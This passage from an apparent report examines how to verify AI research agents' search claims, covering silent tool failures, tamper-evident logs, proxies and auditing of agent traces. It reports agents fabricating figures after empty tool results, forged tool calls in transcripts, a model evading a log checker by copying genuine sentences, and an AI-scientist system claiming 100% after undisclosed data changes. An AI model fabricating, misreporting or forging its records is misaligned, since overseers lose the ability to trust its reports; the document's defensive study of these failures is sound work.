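| The database is suitable | It lacks the relevant journals or has not added recent papers | The database's own description of its coverage, which is not in the log |
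| The wording fits the database | The papers use a different term | Further queries with other terms or the database's subject headings |
| The model reads the results | The software cuts off the list or saves it to a file | The number of results found, the number returned and the text in context |

*"Not found" is not "does not exist"*, a practitioner's blog post from August 2026, describes one such failure, though it is only one person's anecdote. Someone asked an AI agent to verify that an event had happened. The agent searched a chat workspace, got no results and reported that the event never took place, when in fact it had. The agent had put a person's display name, with spaces, into a filter that expected an ID, and the search tool returned an empty list instead of an error.

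A second query had returned so much text that the software saved it to a file, which the agent never opened. The agent had also tested the tool with a query that succeeded because it didn't use the broken filter.

The post recommends a better test, a *positive control*, which is a search for a known item that should satisfy the same restrictions. Suppose an agent searches for trials of a drug in children, published since 2020, and finds none. It could keep the age and date filters and search for a trial of another drug that it knows meets both. If that trial doesn't appear, something is wrong with the filters or the tool. If it does, the filters probably work, though the agent may still have used the wrong name for the first drug. These searches should be marked as controls in the log so that nobody counts them as part of the review.

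On their own, agents seldom investigate an empty result. *SilentProbe* (2026) studied agents using real data services that can fail without an error message. In 94 of 192 complete runs, the last response the agent received was empty. The agent retried with a different value in only 11 of those 94, and none of the retries recovered any data. The agents had tried synonyms, but the service accepted only its own terms, which the agents had never seen. An agent searching a literature database with fixed subject headings could fail in the same way.

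Most of the answers hedged, but silent failures still led to a false negative (a wrong statement that something doesn't exist or didn't happen) in 41% of cases. In 28% of cases, the false negative had no hedge. In 12%, the agent made up a figure. After its tool returned nothing, one agent reported that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies and did not mention that the number came from its training.

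A clear error message makes agents much less likely to answer dishonestly when a tool fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed answered dishonestly between 10% and 25% of the time, depending on the prompt, either stating a value the tool had never returned or making up an excuse for not giving one. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut the dishonest answers by about a factor of ten. Operators should do this, but it works only if the software can detect the failure. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool can't detect that its results have missed the relevant document.

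Many search engines return the closest matches they have instead of an empty list, so a query about trials in children may return ten trials in adults. If the model then writes "We found nothing", it has judged all ten results irrelevant, and a checker needs the saved snippets to repeat that judgement.

A long search that finds nothing is also weaker evidence of absence than it seems. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents with the same search engine on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. For every question, the benchmark's fixed collection contained documents that people had already marked as sufficient to answer it. The agents failed to retrieve any of these documents on between 14% and 40% of the questions.

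Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones, and about half or more of them never retrieved a sufficient document. The least accurate agent made the most searches, with a median of 33 per question, compared with 14 for the most accurate. An agent may therefore list 33 searches in its methods report and conclude that no evidence exists when it has only failed to find it. The questions in this benchmark are deliberately obscure, so the failure rates would be lower for a well-indexed medical topic, but the number of queries would still be a poor measure of coverage.

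In addition, about one in nine searches by Tongyi-DeepResearch, one of the six agents, never reached the search engine because the agent sent a list of queries to software that accepted only one. The software rejected these calls, so a log with an error field would show the failures, but a methods report that counted every attempted search would not distinguish them from searches that ran.

*GroundEval* (2026) suggests a way to judge negative claims. It tests agents on questions such as whether anyone wrote a report after a particular incident at a company. A correct "no" passes only if the agent also checked the places where such a report would be, which are specified in the test software in advance. Unlike with the files in OverclaimBench's folders, nobody has a full list of where a relevant study might be, but the user and the system can agree on a minimum set of places before the search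 starts. If they agree on PubMed and Embase and the log contains no Embase query, the system hasn't searched enough to justify answering "no".

A supportable sentence would report only the search and its result, for example, "Three PubMed queries on 12 November 2026 returned no trials in participants under 18." The queries should accompany it, because a reader who knows the field may notice that they lack a term such as "paediatric".

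### Conclusions that the search did not supply

Combining studies means drawing conclusions that aren't in any single study, so a synthesis should contain some sentences that appear in none of its sources. But a conclusion that the model made up or took from its training can look the same as one drawn from the studies.

*MiroEval* (2026) tried to measure how much of a research report comes from the research. The company MiroMind gave 13 systems 70 text-only tasks in March 2026 and collected their reports along with a record of how each system had worked. A language model extracted the main findings from each record and each report and compared them in two directions. *Process to report* scores whether the findings made during the research reach the report. *Report to process* scores whether the report's conclusions have enough support in the research. These are a selection of the scores:

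| System | Process to report | Report to process |
|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 87.0 | 63.3 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 83.7 | 59.4 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 83.6 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research | 72.9 | 50.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Research | 81.0 | 47.1 |
| Doubao Deep Research | 65.7 | 36.8 |

All 13 systems scored lower in the second direction, usually by more than 20 points. Their reports included most of what they had found, but also a lot that the judging model could not trace to those findings. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 47.1 does not mean that 47.1% of its conclusions had a source.

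In a related set of tasks with attachments, a user supplied a picture of a ranking of fast-growing software companies that showed only names and ranks. ChatGLM Agent's report gave growth rates as if they came from the picture, including 1,000% for the coding company Cursor. Someone with the saved input could confirm that this attribution was false, but not find out where the number came from.

There are several reasons not to rely on the ranking. MiroMind makes the MiroThinker systems, which took the top two places for traceability, and it modelled half of the text-only tasks on queries from internal testing of its own product. Five volunteers ranked the systems on five tasks and put the same three at the top, but that is a small check. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. When MiroMind replaced the GPT judge with a Gemini model for six of the systems, their overall process scores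 rose by 17 to 21 points, and MiroThinker-1.7 moved ahead of OpenAI Deep Research on that measure.

The process record is a larger problem. MiroMind downloaded the reports from each product's official interface, and its process scores rely on the reasoning traces that each system exposes. For commercial products, these traces are probably closer to an activity display than a retrieval log. Gemini Deep Research exposes so little that *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* couldn't measure which of its cited pages the agent had opened. If a product doesn't show a step, a conclusion from that step will seem to have no source. *MiroEval* acknowledges that "unlogged intermediate steps" may explain part of the gap. It therefore measures how well an outsider can trace a report using what the product reveals, but it can't establish how much the systems made up.

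Fan and colleagues had fuller records because they ran the agents themselves. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), they asked whether agents use search to find answers or to confirm answers they already have. They first removed all tools and gave each model four attempts at every question in BrowseComp, a benchmark meant to require browsing. The best model, MiniMax M2.5, still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once.

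They then traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. In more than half of the queries, it came from the model's own reasoning, not from a retrieved page. This share rose above 60% later in the search, when the agents had more retrieved text to draw on.

Finally, they measured how often models used evidence for the correct answer after a search returned it. They counted the evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The four models they tested used it in only 24.7% to 32.2% of cases. This definition misses evidence that an agent used later or without mentioning it, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher, but the result still suggests that agents often don't use relevant evidence they have in context.

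In another experiment, which is harder to interpret, Fan and colleagues removed every document that supported the correct answer and let the agents search what was left. Average success over six models was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when the same models had no search tool. They conclude that agents use search mainly to look for confirmation and do badly when they can't get it. But in the test without tools they instructed models to make their best guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt included an instruction to avoid unsupported speculation. Some of the drop may come from agents that declined to give an answer they couldn't verify. Declining lowers the success rate, but it is what a user should want in an evidence synthesis.

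Liu and Zhu's results also suggest that agents don't answer mostly from memory. On 366 questions, some of their six agents retrieved a sufficient document and others did not. The agents that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Agents answering mostly from memory should have done far better than 2.2% without the document.

Both results can be true. An agent that already suspects the answer will search for it by name, and is then more likely to find the document that confirms it. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that they can't separate skill at searching from queries informed by prior knowledge. The idea behind a cited conclusion may therefore have come from the model, even if the system opened the page before stating the conclusion. This is harmless if the page supports the conclusion and the system looked equally hard for evidence against it. Agents searching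 for confirmation often don't look that hard for opposing evidence, and the queries in the log are the best place to check whether they did.

Suppose the synthesis in the invented run concludes that the treatment works better in older patients. The checker searches the 14 saved texts and the snippets for any comparison between age groups and finds none. The phrase "older patients" first appears in the system's second query, before any result had mentioned age, so the idea evidently came from the model and not from anything it retrieved. The conclusion may still be correct, and may be common knowledge among specialists, but the synthesis shouldn't present it as a finding of the review.

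The system could itself label statements that have no source. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examined a research assistant that marks a statement as "LLM memory" when no relevant retrieved passage supports it. These labels appeared in the study's first set of reports but were almost absent from the second. The assistant may have written fewer unsupported statements by then or labelled fewer of them, and a reader would need the retrieved passages to tell which.

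## Making the log complete, tamper-evident and open to outside checks

Every check so far has relied on the retrieval log, and the operator's own software writes that log. An operator who wanted the invented methods report to look better could add some Embase queries to the log, or delete the failed page requests, before showing it to anyone. A software fault can also lose entries without anyone intending it. An outsider therefore needs some reason to believe the log other than the operator's word. A log that provides one would meet six requirements:

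1. The model cannot write to the log.
2. The recorder covers every route by which information reaches the model.
3. Nobody can change or remove entries unnoticed.
4. The log includes proof of what each source returned.
5. Every statement in the methods report and the synthesis points to the entries that support it.
6. An outside checker can obtain the log and the means to verify it.

### A recorder the model cannot write to

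A model that could write to its own log could make the log match its report. While investigating a 2026 security incident, Redwood Research found forged tool calls in roughly 7% of the agent transcripts it evaluated.

The simplest protection is to give the model no means of writing to the log. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer and keeps two records. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses, methods and decisions, and the application records the agent's actions in a separate log that the agent has no tool to change. The application also fingerprints every file the agent touches, so it can flag a notebook entry that cites a file whose contents have since changed.

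K-Dense BYOK stores the log as files in the project folder, and its agent can run commands on the same computer, so the agent may be able to edit the log even without a dedicated tool. An operator can prevent this by running the recorder under a separate account, or on a separate machine, where the agent has no permission to write.

Brueckner and colleagues also acknowledge that their log doesn't yet capture the software environment, such as the versions of the programs the agent used. Those details are in files the agent wrote. The equivalent mistake in a literature search would be letting the model fill in its own version number or the database's settings.

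### Every route to information

A research agent may receive text from a search tool, a page-fetching tool, a connected database, an uploaded file, a subagent or code that it runs with internet access. If the recorder misses any of these, a checker can't safely conclude that the system never opened a given source. K-Dense BYOK, for instance, lets a user put a question to a panel of models but doesn't show which sources the panel consulted. Smyth and colleagues had to collect subagents' records separately before they could measure what their coding agents had read, because each company's software stored those records differently. A model can also draw on information from its training, which no recorder can log.

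A recorder can also drop events it should have caught. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) documents this in SWE-agent, a widely used harness (the software that runs an agent and records its actions). SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness refused the reply and asked for a single call, but it recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. It dropped calls for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, yet each record still looked complete.

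Reading a record carefully is a poor way to find such problems. Dai and colleagues made one careful alteration to each of 115 records and asked models and people which records were altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% and 42%. A majority of three human annotators flagged 37% of the altered records, fewer than any of the models did, and 10% of the originals.

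A second record, written outside the harness, worked much better. A logging proxy stored every request to the model and every reply, while a monitor stored every process the agent started and every file that changed. A program then compared this outside record with the harness's own. Events missing from the harness's record were omissions, and events found only there were inventions or rewrites.

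With its rules fixed in advance, the program found 64 of 66 planted alterations in runs with GPT-5.5. It found no inventions in the 84 clean records. It reported omissions in 15 of them, and these were real calls that SWE-agent had dropped. In an earlier test, the program wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers extended its list of harmless differences, so an operator will probably need to tune the comparison to its own software.

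Dai and colleagues also asked a model that had access to the rules to add false entries that the program would miss. The model succeeded by copying genuine sentences from elsewhere in the record, and the researchers stopped this with a one-line change that let each genuine sentence count only once. Similar copying in a retrieval log would mean repeating a real query until nine queries became fourteen.

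A proxy between the system and the internet would store each request and page. It should be the system's only connection to the internet, as in Dai and colleagues' 84 runs with GPT-5.5, where the network blocked every other connection. Those runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, but the method should carry over well to literature search. The proxy can't record searches that Anthropic or OpenAI runs on its own computers unless the operator supplies the search tool.

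Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Just three kept a log that the software only adds to.

### Chaining the entries

A hash, or fingerprint, shows whether a single text has changed, because nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that share one. A *hash chain* extends this to the whole log by including each hash in the calculation of the next:

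```
h(i) = H(h(i−1), event i)
```

Here H is the hash function, event i is the text of the i-th log entry, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. The table below shows the last four events of the invented run. Its fingerprints are made up and shorter than real ones, which are typically 64 characters long. In the last column, someone has changed event 24 from "failed" to "success", so that a cited source appears to have been opened.

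| Event | Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Page request, success | 5b0d | 5b0d |
| 24 | Page request, failed | 91ce | e27a |
| 25 | Query, 10 results | 3f48 | 08d5 |
| 26 | Page request, success | c6a3 | 7d91 |

If the editor changes only the entry, a checker who recalculates h(24) gets e27a instead of the stored 91ce, which exposes the edit. If the editor also replaces the stored h(24), the mismatch moves to event 25. To remove the mismatch, the editor has to recalculate every later hash, which changes the last one in the log from c6a3 to 7d91.

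The operator can rebuild the chain this way because calculating a hash requires no secret. The rebuilt chain is internally consistent, so only someone who already has c6a3 can tell that it isn't the original. The operator therefore has to store the latest hash somewhere outside its control, which is called *anchoring*. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions and logs the decisions, supplies the latest hash on request for this purpose. Its design documentation states that a full rewrite is otherwise undetectable.

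Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain without any recalculation. If the operator deletes events 25 and 26, a checker will notice only if they have c6a3 or know that the run had 26 events.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a hash-chained log of 10,000 synthetic events. They tried an edit and a deletion at each of ten positions, and the chain alone exposed nine of each. It missed the edit and deletion at the final event because there is no later entry to check that event against. They also created a second version of the log that branched off from the first. Both versions were valid chains, and only an anchored hash showed which one the recorder had committed to.

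An anchor protects entries only from the moment the operator lodges it, and it can't make them true. Dai and colleagues gave a coding harness its own hash chain and made it write false records as it ran, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. The chain verified in all 28 runs. In Zhao and colleagues' example of the firm with the email agent, the agent's signed and chained log also passes every check, but it lists three external emails while the mail gateway shows four.

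An operator could also run a search ten times and show only the run with the most impressive log. Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, which groups events into batches and includes each batch's hash in the next, offers a partial defence. If each run were a batch, leaving one out would break the sequence. This would work only if the operator anchored every run, including those it later wished to hide.

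### Proving one entry among many

To check one entry against the final hash of a chain, a checker needs every later entry too. That is inconvenient when the log is very long, and worse when it contains other people's searches. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash, the *root*, remains. With four entries whose hashes are a, b, c and d:

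```
ab   = H(a, b)
cd   = H(c, d)
root = H(ab, cd)
```

Suppose the operator has lodged the root, and the checker wants proof that the third entry was in the log. The operator supplies the entry along with d and ab. The checker hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd. If the result equals the lodged root, the entry was in the log when the operator lodged the root. The checker learns nothing about the text of the other three entries.

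Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes and adds one hash to the proof. A thousand entries reach a single hash after ten halvings, so proving that an entry is in the log takes ten hashes of 32 bytes each, or 320 bytes in all. Proofs grow much more slowly than the log. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs a proof of 3 kilobytes.

The main drawback of Merkle inclusion proofs for checking a methods report is that they can show that the log contains a certain PubMed query, but not that it contains no Embase query. To rule out an Embase query, the checker needs to see at least the tool name in every entry. With 26 events, it is simpler to hand over the whole log and use a plain hash chain. Merkle trees become useful when an operator anchors thousands of runs together and wants to show a checker just one of them.

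### What outside tools can prove

Once the operator has a final hash or root, several tools can make it harder to deny or replace. Other tools provide evidence about the sources.

| Tool | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's signature | The holder of the operator's key approved this log | Whether the log is true, and whether the operator signed a different one as well |
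| Trusted timestamp | This hash existed by a certain time | Whether the log behind the hash is true or complete |
| Transparency log | This hash is in a public list that only grows | The same, and whether everyone sees the same list |
| Web archive snapshot | The archive received this page at a certain time | Whether the model received the same page |
| Signed response from a source | The source sent this text in reply to this request | Whether the system made other requests |
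| Attested web session | A named website sent this text during this session | Whether the notary is honest, and whether there were other sessions |

A timestamping service signs a hash of the log together with the time, usually following the RFC 3161 standard, and doesn't need the log itself. *Mandato* (2026), a system for controlling and logging agents' actions, uses such timestamps. A move to "qualified" timestamps, which are legally presumed to have integrity in the European Union, is planned. A transparency log is a public Merkle tree. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that identify websites. A transparency log can be used to prove that an entry is present and that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

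Who runs the logging service matters more than the mathematics behind it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log still requires trust in the operator if the operator also runs the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a public blockchain because the parties don't have to agree on a trusted service beforehand. At the fees they assume, one anchor costs about a fifth of a cent on a low-cost network and nearly $7 on the main Ethereum network. They accept that a timestamp service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties can agree on one. An author and a journal usually can, so a blockchain would add little to most evidence syntheses.

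Web archives are the easiest way to preserve evidence about a source. Zhao and colleagues cite a draft logging standard this way, giving the address and date of an Internet Archive capture. An archived page that matches the saved text is good evidence. A mismatch is hard to interpret because the archive requests the page separately, and may receive a paywall where the model received an article, or a newer version of a preprint.

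A record signed by the source would be better. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request issue a receipt for it. For a literature search, PubMed could sign the query, the time and the ranked results, so a checker wouldn't need to trust the operator's copy. An operator can't adopt this alone, because every database and publisher would have to add the feature.

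Ordinary encrypted web connections confirm the website's identity to the visitor, but they don't provide such a signature. During a session, the visitor and the website share the same secret keys, so a dishonest visitor could write a false reply and encrypt it correctly. A third party shown the session afterwards couldn't tell the false reply from a real one.

Attested sessions solve this by splitting the visitor's keys with a *notary*. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, describe how it works with a system called TLSNotary:

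1. The operator's software and the notary jointly open the connection, and neither can complete it alone.
2. The website replies as usual and needs no changes.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the encrypted session without being able to read it.
4. The operator later reveals chosen parts of the session, and the checker compares them with the commitment.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a related method that uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a website's reply contained certain fields without revealing the rest.

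Size limits are a serious obstacle to notarising downloads of research papers. The public notary that Grigor and colleagues tested allowed 16 kilobytes of downloads per session, and the notaries they ran themselves allowed 64 kilobytes, which is enough for an average web page but far too little for a typical research paper. Larger sessions are possible, but set-up time rises in proportion to their capacity. Even with small messages, notarised calls to language models typically took 15% to 80% longer than direct calls at first. By the 32nd message, when each request repeated a long conversation, they took roughly two to seven times as long.

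Grigor and colleagues also tested a proxy inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. This added only about 1% to 20% overhead. The proxy reads everything in plain text, and the checker has to trust the hardware maker, so they recommend it for public or less sensitive data. It therefore suits open-access papers better than library logins or confidential queries.

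The same tools can attest to calls to the model. An attested copy of the final call would show what text was in the model's context when it wrote the synthesis, as long as the model's provider is honest. The provider's own stored copies of the calls may be a simpler source of evidence. Dai and colleagues retrieved these copies for all 708 model calls from their GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched their own record byte for byte. Such copies are useful only while the provider keeps them and the operator gives the checker access.

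None of these tools shows that the model used a text or that the text is true. Even a flawless attestation proves only that the publisher's website returned the paper, which could still be fraudulent.

### Tying each statement to an entry

Even with an unaltered log, a checker must work out which entry supports which sentence. The system could record these links as it writes. In *generation-time provenance*, the model produces each sentence with a pointer to its evidence, instead of someone looking for a supporting source later.

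Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to do this with documents supplied in advance. For each sentence of an answer, the model names the source document, the exact source sentence and one of three relations:

- *Quotation:* the answer copies or closely paraphrases the source.
- *Compression:* the answer summarises it.
- *Inference:* the answer draws a conclusion from it.

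The difference matters in a synthesis because readers should check an inference more closely than a quotation.

The model was good at naming documents (F1 of 92.4 out of 100) but much worse at matching the document, sentence and relation exactly (51.2). It still outscored 14 other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (42.9) and GPT-5 (17.9). Part of its advantage probably comes from training on the same dataset, because the other models had not been trained on its labelling conventions. The scoring also counts a different but equally good source sentence as wrong. Most models did much better on quotations than on inferences, which is a drawback for evidence synthesis because readers usually want the inferences.

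*TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a retrieval log. Its model links each sentence to a particular tool call and the evidence that call returned. Separate checks test whether the record has the right format, the call exists, the evidence came from that call and the stated relation makes sense. The model's traceability score rose from 77.5% to 93.6% during the final training stage, reinforcement learning, and its provenance F1 rose from 70.7 to 90.5.

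These figures probably overstate how well the method would do on a literature review. The tasks were questions about images, and the answers averaged 2.4 sentences. The researchers also discarded about 40% of the original examples for failing quality checks, which may have left easier ones. One of those checks is still worth copying. They reran the task without the cited evidence and discarded the example if the answer and its provenance stayed the same. This tests whether the evidence affected the result, which a pointer alone can't show.

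TRACER's training also rewards the model for citing a larger share of its tool calls, and a literature system should leave out this reward. It discourages wasteful steps, but a good review needs searches for opposing evidence, which may find nothing. Those searches would lower the reward unless the model cited them.

*Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) presents SCEPTER, a system that makes recommendations from biomedical papers. SCEPTER links every recommendation to at least one extracted claim and every claim to at least one publication, and drops recommendations without such a link. *NumTrace* (2026) checks figures in financial reports. For each number, it records the exact place in the source, what the agent took the number to mean, what it means in the source, any calculation, and the first step at which an error appeared. Reviews of medical trials could use the same kind of record,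 since a correctly copied percentage may describe the wrong group of patients.

If a system did not record the links between its answers and the source text, they can only be reconstructed. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a method that reruns a model on smaller and smaller portions of the source text to find a small passage that gives the same answer. This shows that the passage is enough to produce the answer, but not that the model relied on it the first time.

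The model writes generation-time provenance, so it belongs with the methods report, not the log. Its advantage is that a program can check much of it. The recorder can confirm that the log entry exists and that the quoted words appear in the saved text. A person must then judge whether those words support the model's sentence. The same links would help in checking the methods report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest flagging any claim about an outcome if no action verifies it.

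### Letting outsiders check what the operator cannot publish

An outside checker needs access to the records, but copyright and privacy limit what the operator can share. A hash can commit the operator to a text without revealing it. In the public log, the entry for a paywalled article would contain the address, the time and the hash of the returned text. A checker with a subscription could download the article, hash it and compare the two hashes.

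This comparison can fail even when the paper's content is unchanged, because a download date in the footer or a different method of extracting text from a PDF changes the hash. The operator should hash both the original file and the extracted text, and record which program did the extraction. If neither hash matches, the checker will need the saved copy.

A short text can be guessed from its hash. Someone who suspects that a user searched for a particular disease could hash the likely queries until one matched. Adding a long random number to each text before hashing it prevents this, as long as the operator shares the number only with an authorised checker.

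Encryption allows more selective access. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the public structure contains hashes and basic details such as the tool name, while the full content of each event is encrypted with its own key. An operator can therefore give a checker the keys to, say, three events out of a thousand. But each key derives from a master key for the batch, so anyone who obtains the master key, perhaps through a court order, can read the whole batch.

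In *aiAuthZ*, the operator can also erase content later without breaking the chain, because the hashes are calculated from fingerprints of the content. The log then proves that an event took place without revealing the erased content. Whether this satisfies privacy law depends partly on what the remaining data reveal about a person, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note of their own method.

A hash is of little use to a checker if the original text is no longer available. The operator and the checker should agree in advance who will store the texts, for how long, and on what terms the checker can see them. For research, a university library would be a natural choice because it already has many of the subscriptions needed.

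### Three arrangements

An operator doesn't need every tool at once. The table gives three possible arrangements, each adding to the one before.

| | Cheap | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Separate recorder, hash chain, and a final hash sent to the client or a timestamping service | Logging proxy run by another department or organisation, with saved texts in a restricted store | Attested sessions for key sources and for the model's final call |
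| Cost | About 500 bytes and a tiny delay per event | A second record one to three times the size of the first, plus work to compare them | From a few per cent to several times longer per attested call, with size limits |
| What it adds | Exposes later edits, deletions and rebuilt chains | Exposes events that the recorder omitted or invented | Independent proof of what a source or the model's provider returned |
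| Whom one must still trust | The operator, until the hash leaves its control | Whoever runs the proxy | The notary or hardware maker, the source's website and the model's provider |

The storage and delay figures come from tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, Dai and colleagues, and Grigor and colleagues. None of these tests used literature searches, so the figures are rough guides. Staff time would probably cost more than any of the technology.

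For a review that will influence treatment or policy, the moderate arrangement looks like the best value. Missing events and wrong counts are more likely to mislead readers than forged web pages, and an independent second record is the only one of these tools that exposes them. The strong arrangement makes sense when a conclusion depends on one or two disputed sources. The cheap arrangement is enough for everyday work. There is little reason to delay it, because an operator can't backdate a hash after someone questions a search.

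## Which record raters should rely on

Even if nobody can secretly alter the log, a rater still has two accounts of the search and limited time. The rater may be a doctor deciding whether to use the synthesis, a person paid to score it, or another model whose scores feed into training. Neither account is the better guide to everything, so the choice should depend on the question:

| Question | Rely on | How to check |
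|---|---|---|
| What did the system query, open or count? | The retrieval log | Compare the stated numbers with the events |
| Why did it leave a source out? | The methods report, as testimony | See whether the reason fits the text the model received and the sources it kept |
| Did a source affect the conclusion? | Neither record | Rerun the task without the source, if the answer matters enough |
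| Was the search adequate? | Neither record alone | Ask a specialist to judge the queries, or run a fresh search |
| Is the synthesis true? | The sources | Read the cited passages and judge the studies |

"Testimony" has its ordinary meaning here. A witness may be the only source for some facts, but may also be mistaken or have something to gain.

The log shows how many queries the system ran, but not whether that was enough. Nine queries may be plenty for a rare disease but far too few for depression. A specialist could name five trials that any decent search should find, then look for them among the 131 records in the invented run. A librarian could also run a new search and compare the results. Suppose all 12 cited sources are relevant, and the librarian finds 10 relevant studies, 8 of which are among the 12. The system found 80% of the librarian's studies. If it found the same share of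 all relevant studies, there are about 15 and it missed 3. It probably missed more, because both searches tend to find well-known studies and miss obscure ones.

A synthesis can be wrong even if every claim in it links correctly back to the log. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a system that reviews scientific papers, takes notes as it reads and links each point in its review to those notes. Two people checked 120 review points and the 172 notes those points cited. The system made more errors when taking notes from the paper than when writing the review from its notes. It misread tables, or copied a result correctly but added an explanation that the paper never gave. A rater who checks only that a sentence points to a real log entry would miss both kinds of error.

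### The case for the report

An ordinary reader who could have only one record would often be better off with the methods report. The corrected report in the invented example takes a few seconds to read, while the log of a long run with several subagents can contain hundreds of events. The report can also give the purpose of a query and the reason for an exclusion.

The greatest advantage of a model-written methods report is that it can state the limits of the review. "We did not look for trials published in Chinese" and "We could not tell whether these two papers describe the same patients" may matter more to a reader than any count. An external log would include neither statement because it records only what happened, so readers will notice what is missing only if they know what should have happened.

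People also rely on reports in practice. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with 17 developers, who mostly oversaw their agents through spot checks and rules of thumb. They recommend that software present the report alongside the plan and the log. A rater would then read the report first and use the log to check it.

### What an auditor gains from the log

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of what a rater misses by reading only the finished text. The study examined two "AI scientist" systems, which plan machine-learning experiments, run them and write the paper. It looked for four flaws: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, picking flattering measures, and trying many versions but reporting only the one that did best on the test data.

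Luo and colleagues invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have memorised the answers. In some runs they secretly corrupted 20% of the test labels, so an honest score could not be much above 80%. One system, The AI Scientist v2, twice reported 100%. It had cut down the supplied data or made its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this, so someone with only such a paper would see an excellent result.

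Luo and colleagues then built an automated auditor from Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The auditor received a description of the task, rules for detecting the flaw, and either the paper alone or the paper with the system's logs and code.

| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
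|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did little better than chance. The extra records helped with every flaw, but the auditor still raised a false alarm on 30% of the projects without the flaw. If only 100 of 1,000 projects had a flaw, it would catch about 78 and wrongly flag about 270, so fewer than one in four flagged projects would have the flaw. An auditor like this could suggest where a person should look, but it should not decide whether a project is flawed.

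Some features of the design probably make the logs look more useful than they are. Natural examples of data leakage and metric misuse were scarce, so the researchers inserted these flaws into existing projects. For data leakage, they edited both the code and the logs, which guaranteed that there would be evidence to find. They also always supplied logs and code together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the logs would help on their own. This matters for literature searches, which leave a log but often little code.

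The two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and the auditor's model are old by current standards, but the pattern has held so far. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a later version of the study in which accuracy was 53.7% with the paper alone and 81.5% with the other records.

The flaw most relevant to evidence synthesis is selective reporting. A system could run several searches and describe only the one whose results suited its conclusion. The finished text would give little sign of this because it would leave out the discarded searches. In the machine-learning version of this problem, the auditor caught 32% of cases from the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code.

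### Why people struggle with raw traces

A person cannot read a long log in seconds, as a model can. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a web-browsing agent. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent's interface, Magentic-UI, showed a plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots.

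In the first study, participants found this trace long, repetitive and tiring to review, and they missed small errors that changed the answer. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. A literature system that fills in a missing number from an abstract would make the same mistake.

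The second study compared three ways of summarising the trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The three designs used different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive.

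Several people said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked sensible. A methods report that describes a sensible search has the same effect, and so does a tidy list of queries. A rater who agrees with the approach has still learned little about whether each step worked.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an improved interface that linked each requirement to the relevant part of the trace and marked the requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. In the third study, every participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Two of the four answers in each set were wrong.

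| | Original interface | Improved interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
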